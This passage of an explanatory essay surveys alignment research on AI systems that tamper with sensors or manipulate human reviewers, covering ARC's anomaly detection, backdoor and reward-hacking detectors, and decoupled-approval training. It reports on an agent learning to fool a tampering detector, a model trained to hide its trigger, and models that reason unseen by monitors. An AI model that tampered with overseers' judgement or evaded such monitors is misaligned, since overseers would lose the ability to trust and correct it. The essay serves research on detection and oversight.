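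Experiments have so far dealt with simpler problems. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a detector that catches hidden triggers planted in models, but preliminary tests suggest that it also flags inputs that are merely unfamiliar. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found no detector that worked on all the models and tasks they tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that current tools can show which features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are.

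*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which ARC researcher Mike Winer speaks only for himself, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the method is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

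Winer nevertheless sees a real technical problem in distinguishing making the world good from making the user think it is good. This problem is part of the question of what an AI should be aligned to, which he calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return as executive director, Christiano says he still expects explanations to help people define an AI's goals by the causes of what they observe. ARC has done little on this recently because he thinks the main obstacle will be finding explanations at all. He gives ARC roughly a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which concern explaining and predicting how neural networks behave, before AI overtakes human researchers. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

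## Does tampering leave signs that genuine help does not?

Mechanistic anomaly detection raises false alarms because it flags anything unusual, and good help can be unusual too. ARC's proposed fix relies on tampering's tendency to look odd when someone does only part of it.

Suppose an AI protects the diamond by locking the vault door and switching on an alarm. If we delete the step that locks the door, a robber may take the diamond, but both cameras will then show the same empty pedestal. Now suppose the AI lets a robber take the diamond and tampers with both cameras so they still show it. If we delete the step that tampers with the second camera, the first will show a diamond and the second will show an empty pedestal.

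The AI's predictor already forecasts what the cameras will show for any plan, so overseers could give it versions of the plan with steps missing instead of trying them in a real vault. If it forecasts contradictory footage for any version, the plan probably involves tampering.

Xu's example has five levers. Three build the wall, and the other two each turn on a sensor. The three wall levers can be pulled in eight combinations, including pulling none. In seven of them the robber gets through and both sensors stay off, and in the eighth both come on, so the sensors always match. The two sensor levers can be pulled in four combinations, and in two of those only one sensor comes on.

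Roger and colleagues described a version of this idea in 2023, crediting ARC's work as the inspiration. They hoped an AI that tampered badly would be reasonably likely to leave evidence, whereas honest work done badly would simply fail. They weren't sure the idea was fully coherent, and they acknowledged that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when the tampering failed.

### Matolcsi's objections

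Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, raised four objections. One is that nobody knows how to delete parts of a plan in a principled way. If the AI wrote its plans in English, we could cross out half the sentences, but a powerful AI may use an internal code that people can't read. Researchers could still delete pieces at random or add noise to the AI's internal activity, and Matolcsi thinks such experiments are very promising.

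He also points out that the number of half-plans doubles with every step, so a plan with 30 steps has more than a billion. This worries him less because he expects an efficient search could find the revealing ones.

Delegation is harder to deal with. An AI might hire someone to doctor both cameras. If we delete the hiring, nobody touches the cameras, and if we keep it, both cameras show the diamond, so there is no half-finished stage to find. We could instead delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works, such as "the contractor will doctor the second camera". But the explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the footage would stay coherent if we deleted those. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, is less troubled by delegation. He thinks overseers could watch closely for an AI that creates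 or recruits helpers, and that it would be a mistake to give up on a method early because of such cases.

The remaining objection, which matters most for overseers, is that the test can flag an AI for honest work. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and doctor the cameras, and the AI defends the diamond and every camera. If we delete half of the AI's actions, the robber gets to some of the cameras, the footage becomes contradictory, and the test flags the AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution yet. Roger and colleagues had noticed the same problem: evidence of tampering is plausible both when an AI fights off a tamperer and when a tamperer succeeds.

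In the office example, a supplier sends Ana and Ben a misleading brochure about a weak alloy, and the AI system warns them both. If it warned only Ana, she would reject the alloy and Ben would approve it, so the warnings look like tampering. An AI system that let others manipulate its overseers would do better on this test than one that protected them.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

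Genuine help can fail the test even when nobody else is interfering. ARC describes the test as applied to cameras, and the following case extends it to people.

The company that trained Ana and Ben wrongly taught them that a certain weld is safe in cold weather, so they both approve faulty designs that use it. The AI system teaches Ana how the weld fails, and she starts rejecting those designs while Ben still approves them. The system then teaches Ben, and he rejects them too. If we delete either lesson, the reviewers contradict each other, so the test would flag the lessons.

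Tampering often runs in the opposite direction, from rejection to approval. Ana and Ben both reject a cracked design, the AI system persuades Ana to approve it, they disagree for a while, and then it persuades Ben too. But the direction of a change isn't enough to distinguish tampering from training, because training can also correct wrongful rejections. Ana and Ben may distrust all glued joints because the glues of their youth failed, although modern ones hold. If the AI system shows them the evidence, they move from rejection through disagreement to approval, just as they would if it had deceived them.

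| What the AI system does | At first | After it reaches Ana | After it reaches Ben too | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches them that a weld they trust is unsafe | Both approve | They disagree | Both reject | Right |
| Teaches them that a glue they distrust is safe | Both reject | They disagree | Both approve | Right |
| Persuades them that a crack is harmless | Both reject | They disagree | Both approve | Wrong |
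| Invents a fault in a rival's sound design | Both approve | They disagree | Both reject | Wrong |

The verdicts about the glue and the crack follow the same pattern. Someone could tell them apart only by knowing whether the glue holds and whether the crack matters, in which case they wouldn't need the test.

The direction of change is still weak evidence. An AI system that earns its reward from approvals has little to gain by teaching reviewers to reject its own designs, so the lesson about the weld is mildly reassuring. But a manipulative system might sacrifice a few designs to gain the reviewers' trust. And if overseers treated every move towards approval as suspicious, they would discourage the system from correcting reviewers who are too cautious.

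The test works better for the vault because protecting the diamond changes what both cameras film, so both respond together. A lesson changes one reviewer at a time, just as doctoring changes one camera at a time. The test therefore detects whether the AI acts on observers separately, which isn't the same as whether it misleads them.

The test can also miss tampering that reaches everyone at once. Suppose the AI system posts one false notice on the office wall about the crack. Ana and Ben both approve the design if they see the notice and both reject it if they don't. They agree either way, so the false notice passes the test, although the honest lessons fail it. An altered test rig that both reviewers rely on would pass for the same reason.

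### When the reviewers' errors are independent

Training can reduce disagreement between overseers even when only some of them have had it. Suppose Ana and Ben are each right about 70 per cent of designs and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 42 per cent of designs (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If training raises Ana's accuracy to 90 per cent, disagreement falls to 34 per cent (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). Once Ben has had the same training, it falls to 18 per cent.

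The coin-toss notes from the earlier example lead to the same result in a different way. When only Ana gets the notes, her verdicts no longer depend on the designs, so she disagrees with Ben on half of them. When both get the notes and each follows them 90 per cent of the time, they disagree on 18 per cent of designs.

The pattern of disagreement between reviewers looks like a real sign of tampering. Training and worthless notes start and finish at the same level of disagreement, but disagreement falls halfway through the training and rises halfway through the notes. This would be useful if overseers could be sure that the reviewers' errors were independent, but a fairly small shared blind spot is enough to make it unreliable.

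Suppose that Ana and Ben make the same mistake on one design in eight, passing a flawed design half the time and rejecting a sound one the other half. On the rest, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Training removes this shared blind spot and raises their accuracy on the other designs to 88 per cent.

| Share of designs on which they disagree | Training, independent errors | Worthless notes | Training, shared blind spot |
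|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| After the AI system reaches Ana | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| After it reaches Ben too | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The last two columns match to the nearest percentage point. But the notes reduce each reviewer's accuracy from 70 to 50 per cent, while training with a shared blind spot raises it from about 53 to 90 per cent.

Shared blind spots are also where reviewers need help most. A larger panel can outvote independent errors, but not an error that every reviewer makes. So the test is most likely to give the wrong result for training that corrects errors a larger panel couldn't.

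### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Better tests might solve some of these problems, but only if tampering and genuine help differ in the AI's internal calculations in a way that a test could detect. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, considers the possibility that two mechanisms are clearly distinct but no efficient procedure can determine which one produced a given result.

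His example is Fermat's test for prime numbers, which the Carmichael numbers pass by coincidence. A composite number *n* always passes only if it has no repeated prime factor and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. A prime satisfies this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, satisfies it because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

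Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone who tests random numbers will hardly ever find one. The risk is greater when an AI uses Fermat's test to search for a large prime with an additional property that is rare among primes but common among composites. That search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, nearly every design that wins approval might be sound until an AI system searches millions of designs for one that wins approval and is also very cheap.

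Mathematicians can catch the impostors. If *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. The number 67 breaks this rule for 561, since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. The Rabin–Miller test searches for such violations. But nothing in Fermat's test points to this improvement. People knew Fermat's test long before they had reliable and efficient tests, which Christiano dates to the 1970s. Training might likewise give an AI a mechanism that predicts approval without giving it, or anyone else, a way to tell sound designs from convincing fakes.

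Such an AI could competently choose actions that doctor the cameras while, in some sense, not knowing whether it was protecting the diamond or only making it look safe. Christiano doesn't want to excuse this as an honest mistake, partly because "knowledge" is a vague word and partly because the consequences would be just as bad as if the AI had known.

He puts the chance at perhaps 20 per cent that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That was high enough for it to remain ARC's main plan. He thinks the claim is unlikely to hold because it covers every possible calculation. He has not found a counterexample, but he treats that as weak evidence for the claim, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for one.

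If the claim is false, the problem affects other methods besides anomaly detection. Rewarding an AI for honest answers couldn't teach it a distinction that no efficient procedure can make. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, wouldn't help either, because people could understand every step of the calculation and still not know which mechanism was at work.

Christiano lists three fallback options, each relying on a more specific feature of tampering. His examples are about sensors in general, so we can only infer how well the options suit human reviewers.

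One approach is to make tampering harder than doing the job. People could install many redundant sensors, attack them to find weaknesses, and get other AI systems to help defend them. They could also refuse any plan whose record contains something avoidably suspicious. Christiano finds it frightening to depend on this approach, because the most capable AIs would still "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. When the sensors are people like Ana and Ben, strengthening them means teaching them to spot selective evidence and misleading drawings. If the AI system under review does the teaching, overseers again have to decide whether it has improved them or manipulated them.

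A more modest option is to ensure that tampering can't happen by accident. An AI would then have to aim at it, and the part of the AI that proposes actions might reveal this aim even if the part that predicts results doesn't. Christiano sees detecting this aim as the main obstacle, since an AI that can predict success without distinguishing the mechanisms that produce it might also be able to propose successful plans without distinguishing them. This option seems to work less well for people than for cameras. An AI is unlikely to forge video footage by accident, but if it tries many ways of presenting a design and keeps whatever wins approval, it could easily arrive at flattery without aiming for it.

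The last option is to assume that the AI knows what is going on, and then check that assumption. Researchers would need a precise definition of knowledge and a method that catches any tampering the AI knows about. They would also need to monitor whether the AI understands its situation well enough for the method to apply, for example by tracking how much difficulty it has answering questions about what is happening around it.

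### What detection experiments have found

The 2023 benchmarks by Roger and colleagues contain an early experimental test of the fragility idea. In their simplest dataset, the vault is a short program with a list that contains a "Diamond" object. A "protector" and a "robber" each take several actions, and three measurements then check whether the contents are shiny enough, are hard enough, and include the word "Diamond" when printed. In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rigged the other two measurements.

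Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted examples, 40 per cent are real successes and 10 per cent are fake ones. In another 15 per cent, the measurements contradict each other.

The most promising method uses those contradictions. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate trusted examples from examples with contradictory measurements. Finally, they applied the probe to cases where every measurement looked good, hoping that the model's internal activity would be similar for successful and failed tampering.

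On the diamond programs, this method worked nearly as well as a probe trained on the true answers. It was also the best method for the stories about an AI and its auditor, though far from perfect. On a convoluted text-editing task, it beat the simple alternatives but did much worse than that probe. On a fourth dataset, where a program might pass its tests without being correct, no method did significantly better than the simple ones.

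Roger and colleagues point out that contradictions are weaker evidence of tampering in the text and programming tasks. An innocently wrong program often passes some tests and fails others. Human review resembles these harder tasks more than the vault task. Two honest, well-trained reviewers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will disagree on 18 per cent of designs if their errors are independent.

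In half of the data generated for the diamond experiment, the diamond was safe, but at least one measurement would have looked good even if it hadn't been. Roger and colleagues left these cases out of the evaluation because an AI loses its incentive to tamper whether a detector rewards it for the diamond or punishes it for the rigged measurement. Overseers can't set aside mixed cases so easily, such as when an AI system might give Ana an excellent lesson about welds and flatter her in the same afternoon.

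Johnston and colleagues tested a wider range of detectors on "quirky" language models. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The researchers gave the detectors only easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether they could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with unfamiliar names. Each group had 16 names because, in an earlier version with one name each, a detector could do well just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. Adding names made detection harder on most of the tasks.

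They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For addition, the best detector scored 1.00 on both models. For questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 on Mistral but only 0.58 on Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty behaviour. For judging whether a text was positive or negative, the best scores were 0.76 and 0.74. These scores overstate how well the method works, because they come from choosing the best detector for each task afterwards. No single detector worked on every model and task, and Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique might suit low-stakes uses but needed advances before high-stakes ones.

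Combining several detectors didn't help much. Most of the detectors based on the model's activity succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Detectors based on a different kind of evidence were less closely related to these, but a simple combination of the two kinds still brought no improvement.

In one set of science questions, the correct answer happened to be "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. The best detector scored only 0.64 on Mistral, and Johnston and colleagues think this shift in the answers may have contributed to the low score. A harmless change in the questions may therefore have been enough to hide the difference the detector was meant to find.

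More recent results are better. A detector that Keenan and colleagues published in 2026 makes many small changes to a model's parameters and records how the model's error on each input rises and falls. If a new input relies on the same internal mechanism as the trusted examples, its error should rise and fall with theirs. Keenan and colleagues trained one language model to respond with abuse whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their detector scored 0.98, while four that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On a model trained to hide its trigger from such detectors, their detector scored 1.00.

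The method could also separate two planted triggers from each other and from normal behaviour. That could matter for overseers, because sorting unusual cases into kinds is more useful than only flagging them. If verdicts changed by sleep and verdicts changed by flattery fell into separate groups, people could investigate a few examples of each and decide which group to trust. Nobody has tried this, and planted triggers are much more distinct than anything likely to happen in an office.

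None of these three studies includes a harmless or helpful change to the observers. In Roger and colleagues' stories, for example, the auditor may be deceived, but there is no category of stories in which the AI teaches the auditor to recognise a forged bank statement. Without such cases, a detector could score perfectly and still flag every lesson as tampering. Adding them to the dataset would be a fairly easy way to test whether detectors make this mistake.

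### Reading models' internal activity

Much of the recent work on models' internal activity has a more practical aim than ARC's. Some of it concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how people score the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that can detect it in real time.

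Other tools translate a model's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal state in words, and a third to reconstruct the state from that description. A description earns a high reward if the reconstruction is accurate. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model had an unstated belief that it was being evaluated. The ELK report was about extracting this kind of knowledge, but this method's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

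These tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More broadly, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

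Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly for this reason. It used to focus on fully explaining how models work, but Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. But many monitoring techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

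A reliable monitor of the AI system's internal activity would help with some of the cases above. If it showed that the system had identified the crack as dangerous while persuading Ana that the crack was harmless, overseers would have strong evidence of manipulation. A monitor that only detected attempts to change Ana's mind would be much less useful, because a good tutor also has to work out what she believes and what would convince her otherwise. And if the AI system had misjudged the crack, the monitor might find no deception, even though both reviewers would approve a dangerous design.

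## Can an AI be judged by people it has not influenced?

Monitors have to recognise manipulation once an AI attempts it. Decoupled evaluation instead aims to make manipulation useless by taking the verdict from someone the AI's action couldn't affect. An engineer in another building might judge a single design this way, but a powerful AI could eventually influence almost everyone. Most of the proposals below therefore rely on imaginary judges, such as the overseer in a future the AI considered but didn't bring about.

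### A judge from another future

Christiano and colleagues need such a judge because they would like a powerful AI to get its goals from future versions of its user, since people today don't know enough to evaluate the distant future. The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a different tomorrow with a slightly different version of the user. The user asks what happened to each version and picks the one they would most trust with decisions, probably preferring one who had eaten to one who had gone without food. That version picks a successor in the same way, and after many rounds the last one judges what the AI should do now. The AI predicts all the later answers, so nobody has to wait for these futures to happen.

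The last judge may live in a world that the AI has shaped for years. An AI earning money for its user in a competitive economy might find it easier to make the user happy with being poor than to earn the money. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose that people in one possible future evaluate another, by asking the AI what it predicts will happen there. The AI then gains nothing by making people easy to please, because they don't evaluate their own future.

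Suppose an AI system can follow one of two plans. The first produces careful designs, while the second produces poor designs and flatters the reviewers. Reviewers who experience these plans give the first 7 out of 10 and the second 9. In a future where the system follows neither plan, reviewers ask how each plan's designs turned out, and give the first 7 and the second 3.

Suppose a plan teaches the reviewers that a weld they trust fails in cold weather. They reject twenty designs that use it and are glad they did. Reviewers who were never taught this see twenty apparently sound designs rejected, and rate the plan lower. They would change their minds if they asked how the weld behaves in cold weather and got an honest answer, but they might not think to ask. The proposal also assumes the answer would be honest, because it presupposes a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

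Christiano and colleagues warn that the judge may have different preferences from anyone in the world being evaluated. They still think the basic idea can probably work. They describe it as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt proposed in 2018.

### Feedback on an action the AI didn't take

In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that score well. Normally the feedback concerns the action it has just taken. If that action changed the person who gives the feedback, the changed person does the scoring. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a fairly simple fix:

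1. The AI has a policy, which gives each possible action a probability. It draws one action from this policy at random.
2. It independently draws another action, the query, from the same policy.
3. It carries out the action but not the query.
4. The supervisor says how much they approve of the query as something to do in the original situation.
5. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the supervisor's score.

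The effect is similar to sending a manager each proposal before acting on it, so that the manager judges it before the action can influence them. But the AI doesn't have to wait for an answer, because the supervisor scores an action that the AI drew separately from the one it takes.

Suppose Ana would give honest work a score of 6 and flattery a score of 2, but flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 10 to whatever she scores next. In ordinary training, honest work gets 6 and flattery gets 12, so the AI system learns to flatter. Now suppose the system uses decoupled approval and currently flatters her half the time. Her mood then adds an average of 5 to her scores, whichever behaviour she is asked about. Honest work averages 11 and flattery averages 7. The gap is still 4, so training favours honest work.

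Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training step is the same as it would be without tampering, as long as tampering adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. They think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own scores. If flattery adds 10 only when Ana is asked about flattery, honest work averages 6 and flattery averages 7, so training favours flattery. If the AI system flattered her only 10 per cent of the time, flattery would average 3 and training would favour honest work. In this example, training favours flattery only if the system already uses it more than 40 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may often work if such actions are rare enough, but leave a rigorous analysis to later research.

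This exception could matter a great deal for human reviewers. A reviewer in a good mood may score everything higher, but a reviewer with a false belief about a weld gives higher scores to designs that use that weld and to plans to build more of those designs.

Decoupling protects people's good judgement, but it also removes the reward for improving their judgement. If the AI system fixes Ana's sleep schedule, it gets no credit for any change in her later verdicts. It learns to fix her schedule only if she approves of the idea when asked, and she may not approve while she is exhausted. Uesato and colleagues assume that supervisors already know enough to give accurate approval that accounts for an action's long-term consequences.

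The method was tested in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent receives its feedback as the distance between two blocks in the room, so it can change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average points from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
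| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of an independent query | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards that it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 18 to 6 per cent, the same rate as for the agent with true rewards. But most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval, with or without decoupling. Agents that learned from approval were trained to maximise only their next score, so they gained nothing by seeking out the blocks. Without decoupling, they still tampered when they happened to pass the blocks.

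The detector worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but one trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Uesato and colleagues conclude that detectors work best alongside methods that remove the incentive to tamper.

No people took part in these experiments. The approval came from a program that had learned from the true rewards, and moving two blocks is much simpler than changing a reviewer's mind. The results support the claim about incentives, but don't show how well the method would work when the supervisor is a person who can be persuaded.

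### Leaving people out of the calculation

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) later generalised the idea. It calls part of the world "delicate" if deliberate action can easily harm it and it is hard to say what an AI should want for it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The paper proposes removing the AI's incentive to control these beliefs, rather than specifying which ones it should encourage.

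Path-specific objectives score only some of an action's effects. Let *a* be the action, *ā* a default action, and *Z* the delicate part of the world. Ordinary training scores what happens after *a*, including any changes to *Z*. A path-specific objective scores what would happen if the AI took action *a* but *Z* developed as it would have after *ā*. The action's influence on *Z* therefore can't raise its score.

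In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is classed as delicate, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

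Decoupled approval is a special case in which the delicate part is whatever produces the AI's feedback, and the default action is another action sampled from the AI's own policy.

In the office example, we could treat the reviewers' judgement as the delicate part and leaving them alone as the default. Suppose they would pass 60 of the AI system's designs if left alone, 90 if flattered and 66 if well rested. The path-specific objective counts 60 in all three cases, so the system gains nothing from flattering the reviewers, but also nothing from helping them sleep.

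Someone has to work out what the reviewers would have been like without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues say experiments can't establish this without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step, so they suggest simulating it or using a rough estimate. They add that the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning an AI is unlikely to damage it by accident. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

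People's tastes may not be that robust. In a simulated recommendation service, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in their preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones kept showing people more of what they already liked.

Similarly, an AI system with no incentive to influence reviewers might write excellent notes because the builders need them. After a year of reading those notes, the reviewers might be unable to judge a design without them.

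### Outvoting a rare conclusion

A judge whom the AI can't affect also can't learn from it. Christiano and colleagues want people to keep learning, so they need a way to trust future judges who have changed. They suggest comparing many possible versions of a person, as in the example of the ten-second advertisement and the paperclips.

The method relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody chooses their actions very carefully. For example, before watching any advertisements, a person has no strong preference between most of them, so the resulting futures look equally good. Averaging the conclusions people reach in those futures prevents one carefully chosen advertisement from deciding the verdict. The method doesn't ask the AI to recognise manipulation. Its proposers doubt that the approaches in their report could elicit that judgement, because those approaches can't distinguish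 random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues don't apply this test to tutoring, but suppose an AI predicts 100 futures that look equally good to Ana today. In 95 of them she still trusts the cold-weather weld. In the other 5, after tutoring, she concludes that it is dangerous. The average is 95 per cent in favour of the weld, so the test overrules her tutored judgement.

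This result is right if the weld is safe and the tutor misled her, but wrong if the weld is dangerous and the tutor corrected her. The vote is 95 to 5 in both cases. Similarly, if a nineteenth-century doctor learned about germs in 5 futures and still blamed miasma in the other 95, germ theory would be outvoted.

By asking for a good lesson, Ana could keep it from being outvoted. The test compares only futures that look equally good to her beforehand. If she wants a tutor, the 5 futures with one look better to her than the rest, so the vote would be among those 5. If four different tutors convinced her that the weld was dangerous and the fifth convinced her that it was safe, the majority view that it was dangerous would win. This helps only if the tutors are reasonably independent, which they wouldn't be if the AI system had given all of them the same false evidence.

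The test also depends on manipulation being rare. If the AI tutored Ana in 95 futures and left her alone in 5, its lesson would pass the test whether or not it was true. To defend her against someone else, such as the marketer, the AI would have to consider what that person might have done instead. It may know that an adversary exists but be unable to work out the adversary's options. Christiano and colleagues call the approach their current best guess and say that formalizing it raises many complications.

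### Conditions that people need in order to think

Their own counterexample is that people can think clearly only in a rare mixture of air. If Ana stays sane in only 5 of 100 possible atmospheres, the average mostly reflects the conclusions she reaches in the 95 where she is deranged.

The proposed fix is a presumption in favour of the conditions to which people are adapted, which can override this average. The AI wouldn't have to know why unusual air harms reasoning, only which of the available conditions is most like those people have lived in. If it was unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly.

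Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because an atmosphere doesn't look for weaknesses in the rule as an intelligent opponent would. They see the problem more as a general risk of rapid technological change than as a problem of AI alignment.

This presumption supports sleep more clearly than it supports an AI system's notes or, probably, other new forms of communication. People have long talked things over with a few colleagues they know, but have much less experience of an AI that writes a different explanation for each reviewer, predicts which argument will persuade them, or summarises their colleagues' opinions before those colleagues have spoken. Some of these tools may be very good for people's judgement, but the resemblance rule gives little reason to trust them.

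The rule also doesn't protect people from old forms of manipulation, since flattery from a trusted colleague is a familiar condition. Familiar conditions, such as being well fed and rested, may keep Ana capable of thinking clearly, but someone can still lie to her.

### Which version of a person should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Micah Carroll also led the work on incentive, intent, covertness and harm discussed above. Most alignment methods represent a person with one fixed reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The paper instead uses a family of functions, *R*_θ, where θ represents the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and therefore the person's opinion of those actions.

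Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. By this measure, the best policy for any plan of three or more steps is always to expose him. But the original Bob would never want exposure, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would always want it, even if he later recovered.

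Whether it seems right to ignore the later version of a person can depend on details that the mathematics leaves out. In Bob's case, the obvious response is to ignore the converted Bob. But suppose the same numbers describe Ana, who hates the idea of a course that would make her doubt much of her training, takes it, and is then very glad she did. Now it seems wrong to ignore the later version. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable, and they conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not reveal which version should count.

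They compare eight possible rules:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI can gain this way even if every earlier version objected |
| The person at the start | The AI may entrench their first opinions, or change them in pursuit of their first goals |
| The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | The AI gives up on helping them improve beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
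| The person at each moment, if the AI must not alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do very little |
| The person now, with the AI ignoring all later effects | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One version that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still turn the person into someone else |
| Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Doing nothing may be the only plan that nobody vetoes |

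Surprisingly, an AI that serves only the original person could have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

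Under the veto rule, their own proposal, a plan passes if every version of the person expects it to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing. This allows helpful influence without requiring a definition of legitimate influence. In Bob's case, however, only doing nothing passes. The rule might also block the sleep schedule, since a version of Ana who thinks four hours is plenty could veto it. Every person Ana could become has a veto, including those whom only a manipulator would create. If the AI system could talk her into despising metallurgists, that version of her could veto metallurgy lessons.

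All of this assumes that the AI's designers can list the versions of a person that might come about and can say what would happen if the AI did nothing. Even then, each of the eight rules either leaves room for undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. This doesn't prove that no better rule exists, but Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no straightforward solution. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

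### When a good assistant hides information

The rules above are meant to prevent an AI from exploiting people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an AI with exactly the right goals wouldn't always show people everything. The paper studies an assistant that shares a person's goals but doesn't know their exact preferences, when each of them sees only part of the world. It defines an action as interfering with observation if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but told the person more.

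In one example, a person asks a computer which of ten versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, are available. An assistant knows which versions work with the person's other software, but the person doesn't. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove items from the list. Its best strategy is to hide every incompatible version. The person then assumes the list is complete and picks a version that works.

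Hiding items gives the person less information if they know nothing about how the assistant chose what to hide. If they know that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this broader sense. They also prove that it never needs to hide individual items if it knows nothing the person doesn't, or if it can communicate without limit or penalty.

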